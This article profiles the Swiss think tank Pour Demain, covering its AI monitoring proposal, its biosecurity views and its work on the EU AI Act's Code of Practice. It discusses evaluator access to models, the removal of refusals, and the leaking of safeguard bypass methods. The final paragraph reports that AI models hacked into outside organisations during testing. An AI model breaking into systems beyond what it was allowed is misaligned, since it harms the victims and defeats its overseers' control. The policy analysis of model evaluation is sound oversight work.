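# Pour Demain: how a Swiss think tank moved from Bern to Brussels

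## Founding in Bern and the first Swiss agenda

Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank that researches public policy and tries to persuade governments to adopt its recommendations. Its name means "for tomorrow" in French. It works mainly on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), but also on biosecurity, which means preventing harm from the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous pathogens. Its founding date, founders, original legal form and work before 2022 remain unconfirmed.

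The earliest datable description of Pour Demain comes from a white paper on a workshop held that year, *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, which it published with Reatch, another Swiss think tank, focused on science. *Monitoring artificial intelligence* describes Pour Demain as "an AI-focused think tank", and the German version, *Monitoring von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, uses the same label. Pour Demain was therefore already focused on AI by the time of the white paper, though it may have started with a broader agenda for the future, as its general name might suggest.

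Later descriptions of Pour Demain are looser. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a network of AI experts. Its page for Pour Demain's AI programme manager, *David Marti*, describes Pour Demain as "a Swiss think tank working at the interface of technology and policy". RegHorizon's shorter profile, *David Marti*, adds "science" before "technology and policy". The OECD's page for *Jimmy Farrell*, who leads Pour Demain's work on EU AI policy, omits "Swiss" and describes the think tank as working "across national, regional and international fora". His author profile at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, *Jimmy Farrell*, uses the same phrase.

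Unlike the 2022 label, the staff biographies describe Pour Demain without explicitly mentioning AI and say it works beyond Switzerland. The missing mention of AI is weak evidence of a change in focus, because the biographies are undated and are not a board-approved mission statement, and both Marti and Farrell have "AI" in their job titles. The geographical change is better supported, since Farrell came to Pour Demain from the secretariat of a European Parliament committee, where he had worked on the EU's AI Act. The OECD's categories don't clarify Pour Demain's legal form, because its network lists Marti under "business" and Farrell under "civil society".

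### What a small think tank can do in Bern

The Swiss federal parliament in Bern is part-time. Its two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, normally meet for four sessions a year of about three weeks each, and most members keep another occupation. They have little staff of their own and must vote on subjects that few of them know well. An organisation with a single specialist on laboratory safety or machine learning can therefore help them by briefing a member before a committee meeting or writing the first draft of a text.

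It cannot put that text before parliament itself. A member has to take it up, and members have two main instruments for pushing the government to act. A motion instructs the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, to draft a law or take some other measure, and it is binding only if both chambers adopt it. A postulate asks the Federal Council to examine a question and report on it, and needs the approval of only one chamber. For a newcomer, the postulate is usually the more realistic aim because it commits nobody to a law. If the government acknowledges a gap in its report, that is a good foundation for a later motion.

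Postulate 21.3841, filed in 2021, called for stronger defences against biological agents and bioterrorism. The Federal Council advised parliament to reject it, arguing that a further report would yield nothing new (Magnin, 2023). It said its existing reports on biological risks were a solid base, to which it would add relevant findings from the coming reviews of the Covid-19 crisis. It also pointed to the internationally recognised centre at Spiez for nuclear, biological and chemical protection. On 16 March 2023 the National Council rejected the postulate by 106 votes to 78. The Swiss People's Party, the Liberals and the Centre decided the vote.

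The postulate would have passed if fifteen members had changed sides. It failed because of the claim that the government already had the information. Anyone who wants a report from the Federal Council has to show beforehand which question the existing reports leave open. A think tank can do that groundwork for a member who has no time for it, though nothing connects Pour Demain with this postulate.

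Organisations can also try to influence a bill before it reaches parliament. The government publishes a draft for consultation and asks the cantons (Switzerland's 26 member states), the parties and interested organisations for comments, though anyone may respond. Opponents of a finished law can force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures, so the government has good reason to find out early who objects and why. A small organisation with a precise amendment may get a hearing at this stage that it would not get once positions are fixed.

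Think tanks can also bring people together, and the 2022 workshop is the clearest example from Pour Demain's own work. Pour Demain organised it with the Franxini Project, an initiative of Reatch, during parliament's summer session, when the members were already in Bern. Reatch and Pour Demain list the participants as members of the National Council, civil servants, researchers and business representatives. The group developed a proposal for monitoring AI in Switzerland. The choice of guests makes sense given the procedure above. A National Council member can file a postulate, the civil servants would have to write the report, and researchers and firms can point out early what would not work in practice.

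Switzerland is not in the European Union and has no vote on its laws, but the EU is its largest trading partner, and Swiss firms must follow EU rules for whatever they sell there. A decision in Brussels can therefore matter more than one in Bern to a company that builds software in Zurich and sells it in Munich. A think tank that focused only on the Swiss parliament would miss much of the law that applies to Swiss developers.

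### Biosecurity and the safety of laboratories

Outside AI, Pour Demain's clearest position is on high-security laboratories, where researchers handle dangerous pathogens. Laurent Bächler, its programme manager for biosecurity, set out this position in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, in a printed debate with Mirco Schmolke, a professor of virology at the University of Geneva. The debate dates from 2023 or later, when Pour Demain was already working on AI, so it is not evidence of what the think tank did first.

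Bächler starts by citing over 300 documented laboratory infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, which involved 51 pathogens and caused eight deaths. That is about 14 infections a year and a death every two or three years, which is not much for the whole world. He argues that many accidents go unrecorded because nobody has tried to collect reports of them systematically. This is plausible, but the true figure is unknown.

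The more serious part of Bächler's case concerns gain-of-function experiments, in which researchers alter a virus to give it a new property, such as spreading more easily. He cites the Harvard professor Marc Lipsitch, who estimates that the release of an influenza virus made more dangerous in this way could kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. The upper figure is 700 times the lower one, and Bächler gives no probability for such a release. He adds that synthetic biology and AI are turning biotechnology into an engineering discipline, and that the World Health Organization thinks smallpox, which no longer circulates anywhere, could be reconstructed.

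From there he turns to Swiss supervision. Some high-security laboratories, he writes, go for years without an inspection. He does not blame the cantonal authorities, who in his view do very good work but often lack the resources. His three demands follow from this:

- Biosafety officers, the people responsible for safety inside a laboratory, should have to take mandatory courses.
- Staff should be able to report accidents without fear of sanctions, and the statistics should be public, as in Canada.
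- An independent national inspectorate should oversee biosafety, on the model of the one for nuclear power.

The reporting system is meant to address the lack of data he complains about. People who expect punishment for a mishap have a motive to keep quiet about it, and an authority that never hears about small failures cannot anticipate a larger one. He also argues to researchers that a single serious accident could destroy public trust in virology and, with it, hopes of future successes. He notes that other sectors with comparable risks already accept such controls. Zurich Airport, for example, checks the trustworthiness of its employees.

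Schmolke thinks the debate over gain-of-function work has become so polarised and simplified that the public imagines virologists making pathogens deadlier more or less at whim. He argues that the experiments answer questions that matter early in any pandemic, such as how a virus adapts to a new host and whether it is as dangerous afterwards. Computer models and milder pathogens can replace them only to a limited extent, because the milder ones often behave differently. In Switzerland, he says, work with highly pathogenic agents needs a permit. The application must contain a detailed risk assessment, and an independent expert panel reviews the risks before approval. This happens at national level, so the same safety norms apply across the country, whereas American universities typically rely on their own committees. Staff train under supervision before they may experiment alone.

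Bächler and Schmolke disagree less about the experiments themselves than the format suggests. Bächler calls them risky but does not ask for a ban, and all three of his demands concern supervision. They disagree mainly about inspections. Schmolke writes that inspectors regularly and independently check safety-relevant equipment, such as air filters and waste sterilisers, while Bächler writes that years can pass without a visit. Both could be right if inspections are regular but far apart, or if practice differs between cantons, and neither gives a figure that would settle it. Schmolke's strongest evidence concerns the careful national permit procedure, which determines which projects may start but does not guarantee that a canton has enough inspectors to check on them three years later. A national inspectorate would fill that gap. Schmolke does not respond to the idea of sanction-free reporting.

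Bächler mentions that in 2023 the National Council and the Federal Council commissioned a review of how the authorities supervise these laboratories. He does not credit Pour Demain with the review or name the parliamentary instrument behind it, but it sounds like a successful postulate. It was narrower than the postulate that failed in March of that year, which requested a broad report on biological defence.

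### Catastrophic risk and longtermism

Policy researchers would call a release on the scale of Lipsitch's estimate a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could harm very large numbers of people. The standard example is a severe pandemic, and another is the misuse of powerful AI. Parliaments deal badly with such risks because they mostly learn from things that have already gone wrong, and a disaster that has never happened has no statistics and no victims to demand a law. The expected damage can still be large. If a hypothetical accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100 million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year.

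Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that future people count as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that some present choices will affect how their lives go or whether they live at all. Critics often dispute the last claim, since hardly anyone can foresee a policy's effects over centuries. Others object to weighing people who may never exist against the needs of those who do.

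The clearest Swiss example of this view turning into policy work is the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, which Seifert and Stauffer announced in 2021 and which openly adopted the view. They argued that civilisation must survive global catastrophes if it is to flourish in the long term, and that policy is the place to intervene because governments and international organisations are the most powerful means of deliberate coordination. They chose to begin with how officials make decisions, through training and research, because they expected better decisions to make three other approaches easier: changing public narratives, giving future generations a voice in institutions, and putting unlikely but extreme dangers on the political agenda. They also chose to work at the international level rather than the national one, reasoning that protection against global catastrophes benefits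 every country and needs all of them to cooperate.

Their post does not mention Pour Demain. The Simon Institute had no plans to make policy recommendations in the foreseeable future, whereas recommendations are Pour Demain's main product. Pour Demain does not use the word "longtermism" to describe itself in the white paper's summary or the staff profiles. Its case for safer laboratories does not depend on the idea, since anyone who cares only about people alive today already has sufficient reason to want laboratories that store lethal viruses inspected.

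## The turn to artificial intelligence in Swiss policy

Pour Demain began its Swiss work on AI by asking the federal government to find out which AI systems were in use in Switzerland and what effects they had. It made this request in the white paper that followed the 2022 workshop. The lead authors were David Marti of Pour Demain and Luca Schaufelberger, co-head of the Franxini Project.

The Federal Council had no plans for an AI law at the time. The Social Democratic politician Min Li Marti (not the Marti of Pour Demain) quotes several of its statements in *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, a set of slides on the role of politics. In 2016 the Federal Council said that experts disagreed about when breakthroughs would come, and that it was hardly possible to predict the opportunities and risks. In 2022 it concluded that Switzerland did not need a new general legal framework for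 the time being.

### The proposal to monitor AI

Reatch and Pour Demain did not challenge that conclusion, but they complained that nobody knew how often AI systems made mistakes in the power supply or when assessing applications in place of a person. The government had adopted AI guidelines in November 2020, but most of its activity concerned its own offices, while most Swiss AI was used elsewhere.

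Marti and Schaufelberger wanted the monitoring to cover AI systems already in use or close to it. It would show where AI could cause damage, where it would be useful but was still missing, and where people were dealing with it without realising. The priorities were critical infrastructure and sectors where AI might violate rights such as privacy. The results could later support safety tests and quality labels. Companies had little to fear, because the monitors would study only products on the market and see no more than an ordinary customer.

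A federal or cantonal office would commission each project and universities would carry it out. Marti and Schaufelberger wanted to keep the state in charge so that the research would answer questions policymakers had, officials would learn about the technology, and the government would not become dependent on outsiders. They also expected monitoring to help companies find new markets and spot risks.

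They proposed two pilot projects. The first would cover one application in one sector, such as image recognition in hospitals. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors could order a sample survey of how many hospitals use such software. Researchers would draw on publications, patents and hospitals' announcements, and send questionnaires where these did not provide enough information.

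In the second pilot, called "meta-monitoring", researchers would decide what to monitor next by drawing up criteria and applying them to candidates such as self-driving cars, surveillance systems, social media and weapons. Marti and Schaufelberger wanted special attention for neglected subjects, noting that social media algorithms already had plenty of critics while hardly anyone discussed AI at energy companies.

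The hospital pilot would have answered a narrower question than the one Marti and Schaufelberger began with. Counting the hospitals that use image recognition shows how common the software is, but not how often it misses a tumour. Measuring that requires comparing the software's output with confirmed diagnoses, which an ordinary customer cannot see. Marti and Schaufelberger presented the count as a first measurement and left the next step open, which is reasonable for a pilot but leaves the harder measurement for later.

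They acknowledged that a government that watches a single technology may miss something important in another, and that Switzerland had no clear definition of AI to set the limits of the field. They replied that specialists get better results than generalists, that investment in AI had grown exponentially for ten years, and that early warning for other technologies could continue alongside. They thought existing legal mandates were enough for the pilots, though broader monitoring might need new legislation.

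According to the English version of the white paper, National Council members had already filed the first "motions" for AI monitoring in the first half of 2022. The German version uses "Vorstösse", a general word for parliamentary proposals that includes the weaker postulate, so the English wording may overstate how far the idea had advanced.

On 14 November 2022, Marti and Schaufelberger made their case in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), one of the country's leading newspapers. Their article's headline translates roughly as "Switzerland needs a clearer view of artificial intelligence". The article was well timed, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later and AI began to receive wide press coverage.

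### AI in hospitals and the power supply

The white paper suggested that, if the government did not act, a university institute, a consultancy or a non-governmental organisation could start the meta-monitoring on its own and use the results to win officials over. Pour Demain's next publication resembles this fallback, although there is no record that it grew out of the plan. The 2023 study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure, by Tobias Häberli, David Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler, covers the two sectors that the white paper used as examples.

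Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, evidently the English title of the same study, is based on interviews with experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and healthcare about their use of AI. Pour Demain expected both sectors to adopt AI quickly. The hoped-for benefits were more personalised treatment, less work for health professionals and a more resilient power grid.

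The experts were unsure who is liable when an automated decision goes wrong. Suppose software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the radiologist trusts it, and the patient goes untreated. The patient could blame the hospital, the radiologist or the manufacturer, and each could blame the others. A hospital that cannot estimate its share of the risk may put off buying a useful tool, or buy it and assume that somebody else will pay.

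They also worried about how to use AI in a fair, secure and controlled way, and they lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates that are normal for other technologies in their industries. A hospital can rely on a pacemaker's approval instead of testing its safety itself. Approving AI is harder. A program trained on images from one type of scanner may do worse on another, and an update can change its behaviour after it has been tested. Without a recognised scheme, every buyer has to judge the product alone, which is difficult for a small regional hospital. The gap also makes the liability problem worse, because courts have no accepted standard for judging whether a hospital took proper care.

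These findings show which problems concerned people in the two sectors, but not how common those problems were. Organisations that agree to an interview about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest, and an expert can worry about security where no failure has occurred. The sample is also small. Even if Pour Demain had drawn the 38 organisations at random and half had reported a problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. The published summary does not explain how Pour Demain chose the organisations, and it contains no recommendations.

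Federal bodies later studied some of the same topics, without any visible link to Pour Demain. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Energieversorgung* (Holles and Fulterer-Burkart, 2025) is a 113-page report for the Federal Office of Energy on what AI means for the security of the energy supply.

The Federal Council's *Chancen und Risiken von KI-Systemen in der Cybersicherheit* (2025) deals with security more generally. It notes that energy and medical care already depend heavily on computer systems, and that AI makes these systems more complex and their results harder to trace. It describes how criminals can use AI to deceive people and attack computers, and how they can attack AI systems themselves. Defenders can use AI too, for instance to find weak points early, and the Federal Council leaves open which side will gain more in the long run.

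That report also shows how slowly postulates work. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, filed the request in June 2023. The Federal Council supported it in August and the National Council adopted it in September, but the report took until 12 December 2025.

### The Council of Europe convention and Swiss law

On 4 July 2024 the Swiss online law journal *Jusletter IT* published Marti's next listed work, an article on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Judging by the article's subtitle, which refers to the treaty's "origin, content, outlook", it seems more like an explanation for lawyers than a list of demands.

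The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the European Union. Its 2024 convention on AI commits the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. They must ensure that the risks of AI systems are assessed and that people whose rights a system has seriously affected can complain. The duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other private companies, but it has considerable freedom in how it does this, so it can ratify the convention and still choose between strict and light rules for business.

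Switzerland could help write this treaty, but it has no vote on the EU's AI Act. In a report on international AI rules, the federal administration (Bundesverwaltung) saw an opportunity for a small country to influence the outcome while the debate was still at an early stage. It also warned against letting Swiss law diverge too far from international law, since Swiss companies need access to foreign markets and supply chains.

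By the time Marti's article appeared, the Federal Council was reconsidering its 2022 position. On 22 November 2023 it had ordered a review of whether and how Switzerland should adapt its rules for AI. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) shared the task with the foreign ministry's Europe division. According to BAKOM, the review consisted of a legal analysis, a comparison of countries and a survey of existing and planned rules in each sector.

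On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention and make the changes to Swiss law that this requires, Thouvenin reports in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*. The article covers what the law should require of private parties on transparency and data protection. The treaty leaves states the most room in this area, so lobbying is most likely to matter there.

Bühlmann reported in *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* on 5 October 2026 that the government was still drafting the law for consultation. The draft should cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision in particular. A consultation normally lasts at least three months, parliament then has to debate the bill, and opponents may force a popular vote. Switzerland will therefore not ratify the convention in 2026, and ratification in 2027 would be quick by Swiss standards.

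Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), published on 28 October, confirms that the Federal Council is relying on the convention. It adds that the government wants to take stock of where public authorities use AI and where this creates risks. This is close to what Marti and Schaufelberger requested four years earlier, but it covers only public authorities, which they considered too narrow a focus. It might include publicly run hospitals, depending on how the government defines an authority, but probably not a private energy company or a software firm in Zurich.

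Pour Demain made a clear public demand only at the first step in this sequence, when it called for the monitoring pilots of 2022. Its 2023 study identifies gaps in liability and certification that a new law could fill, and Marti's 2024 article shows that the think tank was following the treaty closely. Neither is evidence of what Pour Demain wants in the Swiss implementing law.

### The case for lighter rules

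Business associations began with what Switzerland could gain from AI. In *KI in der Schweiz* (2026), the business federation economiesuisse expects AI to affect nearly every part of the economy and society, to take over repetitive mental work as machines once took over repetitive physical work, and to raise productivity. It acknowledges ethical and legal questions, but the paper's title calls for good conditions "with proven instruments". Swico, the Swiss digital industry association, also refers to industrialisation, attributing the country's rise to early use of new technology and bold projects. It sees Switzerland in a leading position for the AI economy.

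The usual argument for relying on existing Swiss laws is that they already punish fraud, protect personal data and make people pay for damage they cause, whether or not a computer was involved. A special law for AI could be out of date within a few years, and its paperwork would burden small companies most. Swiss firms that sell AI in the EU must comply with the AI Act anyway, so a different set of Swiss rules would make them do much of the work twice.

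This is a good argument against a large new law, but existing liability law helps a hospital only if the hospital can work out how it applies, and the experts interviewed in 2023 could not. Courts may settle the matter in time, but only after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Official guidance or an industry standard would be faster and would not need an AI law, so supporters of light rules could accept either. They could also accept the monitoring proposal, which imposed no duties on companies and might have shown that a sector needed no new rules.

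*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the Federal Council member whose department includes BAKOM, wants weak regulation of AI. It also describes growing pressure from parliament for stronger regulation.

### When catastrophic risk enters the debate

Liability and fairness concern harm to a particular patient, customer or job applicant. Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are different. For example, someone could use a powerful model to develop a biological weapon, or people could lose control of a system more capable than they are. Certifying hospital software would do little to prevent either.

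In their 2022 white paper, Reatch and Pour Demain wrote about accidents, misuse and fundamental rights, but not about such scenarios. They came closest when they stressed infrastructure whose failure would have severe consequences, and when they listed weapons among the subjects for later monitoring. The description of Pour Demain at the end of the paper is broader. It presents the think tank as a non-profit association concerned with pandemics, climate change and new technologies, which aims to benefit "present and future generations". Pour Demain's mission therefore included an interest in large and distant dangers, but this interest did not shape the AI proposal.

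The summary of the 2023 study covers only liability, fairness, security, control and certification, and the convention that Marti explained in 2024 is a human rights treaty. Thus none of Pour Demain's Swiss AI publications from 2022 to 2024 has catastrophic risk as its declared subject. This may have been tactical, since a think tank with a handful of staff has to begin with work that officials can approve. Swiss officials had a use for a survey of hospital software, but in 2022 few of them would have commissioned a study of AI that escapes human control.

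Swiss politicians took up the larger risks of AI in the autumn of 2026, ahead of an international AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. On 2 October Schurter reported that National Council members from all parliamentary groups wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. A motion then called for international rules on severe AI risks. The Federal Council opposes the motion but shares part of its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (13 November 2026). Parliament can still adopt the motion. No available source connects Pour Demain with the motion or with the members' appeal.

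Competition for parliament's attention has since grown. Bühlmann describes a new parliamentary group on AI, led by Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, with almost 30 members from both chambers. It plans visits to companies and institutions and about two events a year during parliamentary sessions, the first in the winter session of 2026. The American software company Salesforce and swissAI, an association of AI users, provide expertise and examples, and a consultancy runs the secretariat. These supporters can suggest topics but not vote. In 2022, Pour Demain and Reatch had organised their own meetings between politicians and specialists. The new group is open to more supporting organisations, so a think tank could join and raise risks that a software vendor has less reason to mention.

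### David Marti and the OECD

Marti is the only author named on all four of these publications. He has a background in physics, data science and technology policy, and worked at the Federal Office for the Environment and for a renewable energy company before joining Pour Demain. That may help explain why Pour Demain covered the power supply so early in its AI work.

He also belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, according to his OECD profile, *David Marti*, which gives no starting date. The OECD cannot pass laws, but it influences governments through principles and recommendations that they may adopt. Membership gives Marti access to specialists from other countries and a chance to comment on work that officials in Bern will read. It does not make his views those of the OECD, as the profile states.

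*David Marti*, his profile at the legal publisher Weblaw, describes him as AI policy lead with a team, and Pour Demain as "a European think tank" instead of a Swiss one. Weblaw's list of his publications includes the July 2024 article, so this version dates from that month or later.

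## Expansion to Brussels and work on the EU AI Act

Pour Demain's Brussels branch is called Pour Demain Europe. In August 2026 it was looking for an AI safety adviser to join a team split between Brussels and Switzerland. The job advertisement, *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety*, said the adviser could either live in Brussels and deal directly with the EU institutions, or do technical research from elsewhere and travel to Brussels often.

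By then Pour Demain had been working on EU law for nearly a year and a half, if not longer. In March 2025 Alejandro Tlaie, then an independent researcher, and Jimmy Farrell, who leads Pour Demain's EU work, published *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on testing AI models. By January 2026 Tlaie was at Pour Demain in Brussels, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

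Farrell already knew the AI Act well, having worked for the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market and consumer protection committee, one of the two that led the Parliament's work on the law. He has also worked closely with industry as a public affairs consultant and belongs to the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, according to his OECD profile, *Jimmy Farrell*. His Tech Policy Press profile, also titled *Jimmy Farrell*, calls him "co-lead". The other co-lead's name is unconfirmed, as are the Brussels branch's opening date, legal form, staff numbers and budget. Pour Demain's profiles differ in labelling it "Swiss" or "European", but this does not establish when it expanded.

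Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave Pour Demain $70,000 for general support in the 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. That would pay for roughly one adviser for a year. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies that Pour Demain wants the EU to supervise more strictly. Pour Demain's public demands do not favour Anthropic, but a think tank that takes money from an investor in the industry should expect questions about its independence.

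### Why Brussels mattered

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, applies in stages, and covers American and Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU. Part of it concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

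Providers of such models must document how they built them, give information to the firms that use them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the general threshold. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Pour Demain's EU proposals mostly concern this smaller group.

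The Act describes these extra duties in a few lines. The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance with the law in other ways, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, is responsible for enforcement. According to the European Commission, the Office can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and apply sanctions.

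The Parliament had finished its work on the Act before Farrell and Tlaie published their paper. The drafters of the Code were about to decide what a vague duty such as "evaluate the model" would mean in practice. Organisations could comment on the draft Code without finding a politician to file a proposal for them.

Not every comment had the same chance of success. Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, concluded the opposite. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter's summary of their investigation, nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, while 350 organisations from civil society, research and European business had more limited opportunities to take part. The share of American companies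 is unsurprising because most leading providers are American. It is more troubling that the other participants learned little about what happened in those workshops.

Pour Demain says it coordinated AI safety groups at key moments of the drafting. This was a sensible use of a small staff, because a joint position from several organisations is harder to ignore than a single comment among hundreds.

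### How deeply outside testers should look

Pour Demain's most distinctive demand is that independent testers be able to examine the inside of a model. Testers with "black-box" access can only enter questions and read the answers. If a model refuses to help make a virus more contagious, they cannot easily tell whether it is incapable of helping or has only been trained to refuse. Testers who can read its internal activity, or train it further to remove the refusals, have a better chance of finding out.

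Tlaie and Farrell argue that black-box tests can miss hidden risks and that public trust requires deeper examination by outsiders. Unlike the developer's staff, outside testers have no obvious interest in a good result. Pour Demain also made this case in a policy brief written for the Code. According to OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations*, the brief recommends combining black-box tests with two other methods. In "de facto white-box" tests, evaluators examine the model's internals through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of the model. "Outside-the-box" tests draw on other material, such as documents about how the company trained it. OpenMined welcomed the brief, but it has an interest in the outcome because it develops software for controlled access to models and the brief presents OpenMined's work as a solution.

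Companies' main objection to giving evaluators access is security. Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. Evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out its size and design. They could leak methods for getting around its safeguards or carry know-how to a competitor. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to prepare a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time that the company needs elsewhere.

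Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, logs of everything an evaluator does and a dedicated contact person. That is convincing for documents but less so for the model itself, because a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the whole product. Controlled interfaces are meant to prevent this, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some more advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient for very large computations.

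Tlaie and Farrell also address the objection that there is not yet an established group of evaluators who could do the work. The objection is partly circular, since few people will specialise in tests that no company allows. A requirement in the Code would create demand for evaluators, though the first evaluations might be poor.

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, already required independent testing before the release of a model with systemic risk. The Decoder reported that the testers could include the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell's paper came four months later, and its contribution to the debate was about how deep outside testing should go.

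The final Code kept outside evaluation but allows exceptions. A company can do without it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the checks, or if it looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. Evaluators should receive "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code does not define these terms in practice, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a definition for each:

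| What evaluators receive | Term in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| Grey-box access (some of the model's internals) and substantial information | State of the art | Models with significantly greater capabilities |
| White-box access (all internals, and the ability to train the model further) and comprehensive information | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

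The proposal also aims to give evaluators enough time. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest evaluations in the proposal last more than 20 working days, which would let evaluators design their own tests and repeat them, but could delay a release.

Pour Demain says it shaped the Code's provisions on "third-party evaluator access beyond black-box testing". That claim is only partly right according to its own researcher's interpretation of the Code, under which black-box access is "appropriate" in some cases. The Code allows deeper access but does not clearly require it, and a company that wants to reveal little can argue that its new model is only a minor update.

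Pour Demain also claims influence on the Code's rules for enforcement and for reporting serious incidents. The reporting rules require companies to inform the AI Office within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a job advertisement, and hundreds of organisations tried to influence the Code.

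### Staff for the AI Office

The AI Office needs staff to read the incident reports and judge the test results. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the office had only about 85 staff, around 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200 in 2025. The equivalent British institute had over 150, although Britain had no comparable law to enforce. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from across the member states.

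Pour Demain addressed the problem in a report on the office's funding and staff, and in a joint statement with signatories from civil society and industry. Farrell returned to it in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Farrell (2026) pointed out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the British institute published its own tests of the model within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network without help.

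Farrell attributes this speed to how Britain hires. The government pays technical experts double the normal civil service salary by booking the cost as research spending, and it approves whole classes of posts at once. The AI Office, by contrast, offers its technology specialists contracts that it renews every year, for six years at most. Its post of lead scientific adviser, which opened for applications in late 2024, was still vacant. Farrell wants better pay, permanent contracts and a direct line from the office's experts to the President of the Commission when a model's abilities jump. He also welcomes a €9 million tender for outside model evaluations, which could help produce the evaluators the market lacks.

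The Commission has reasons to hesitate over raising pay for AI specialists, because its departments share common staff rules and other staff would ask for the same. Permanent posts are also risky because AI skills go out of date quickly. But a specialist who faces renewal every year and must leave after six years has little reason to turn down a much higher salary at an AI company.

The office has grown since then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). On 31 July, Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people would join to monitor AI companies. These new posts are probably the about 40 to which Pour Demain says its advocacy contributed, along with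 a European Parliament statement that repeated its call.

With the new posts, the office would have about 180 people, still fewer than Voss wanted for 2025. It is impossible to say how much of the increase is due to Pour Demain. Voss had made the same demand 16 months before Farrell's article, and the existence of a model that could break into company networks by itself was probably a stronger argument for more staff than any think tank publication.

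### Approval before release

Farrell's most ambitious proposal is that a future revision of the AI Act should require general-purpose models with systemic risk to be authorised before release. Companies that make medicines, aircraft or chemicals usually cannot decide by themselves whether to put a product on the EU market. The Act itself requires a check before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, but not for these general-purpose models, although they could do more damage.

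He argues that public safety should not depend on a company's restraint. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, but OpenAI announced a similarly capable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and planned to release it much less restrictively. The EU could not have required either company to get approval first.

The comparison with medicines is weak because regulators have well-tested methods for judging a drug, whereas evaluators of AI can easily miss a dangerous ability, as Tlaie and his colleagues warn in their work on access. An official approval could then give people more confidence in a model than it deserves. A small AI Office might also slow down approvals, and companies could respond by releasing their best models in Europe later or not at all. Better staffing and deeper testing would reduce these problems, so authorisation makes more sense as a later step than an immediate one.

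Authorisation before sale would also come too late to prevent some accidents. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, a few days after OpenAI reported a similar case. Farrell partly answers this concern by pointing out that the Act already applies during training if a company intends to sell the model in the EU, so the AI Office can ask questions long before the release.

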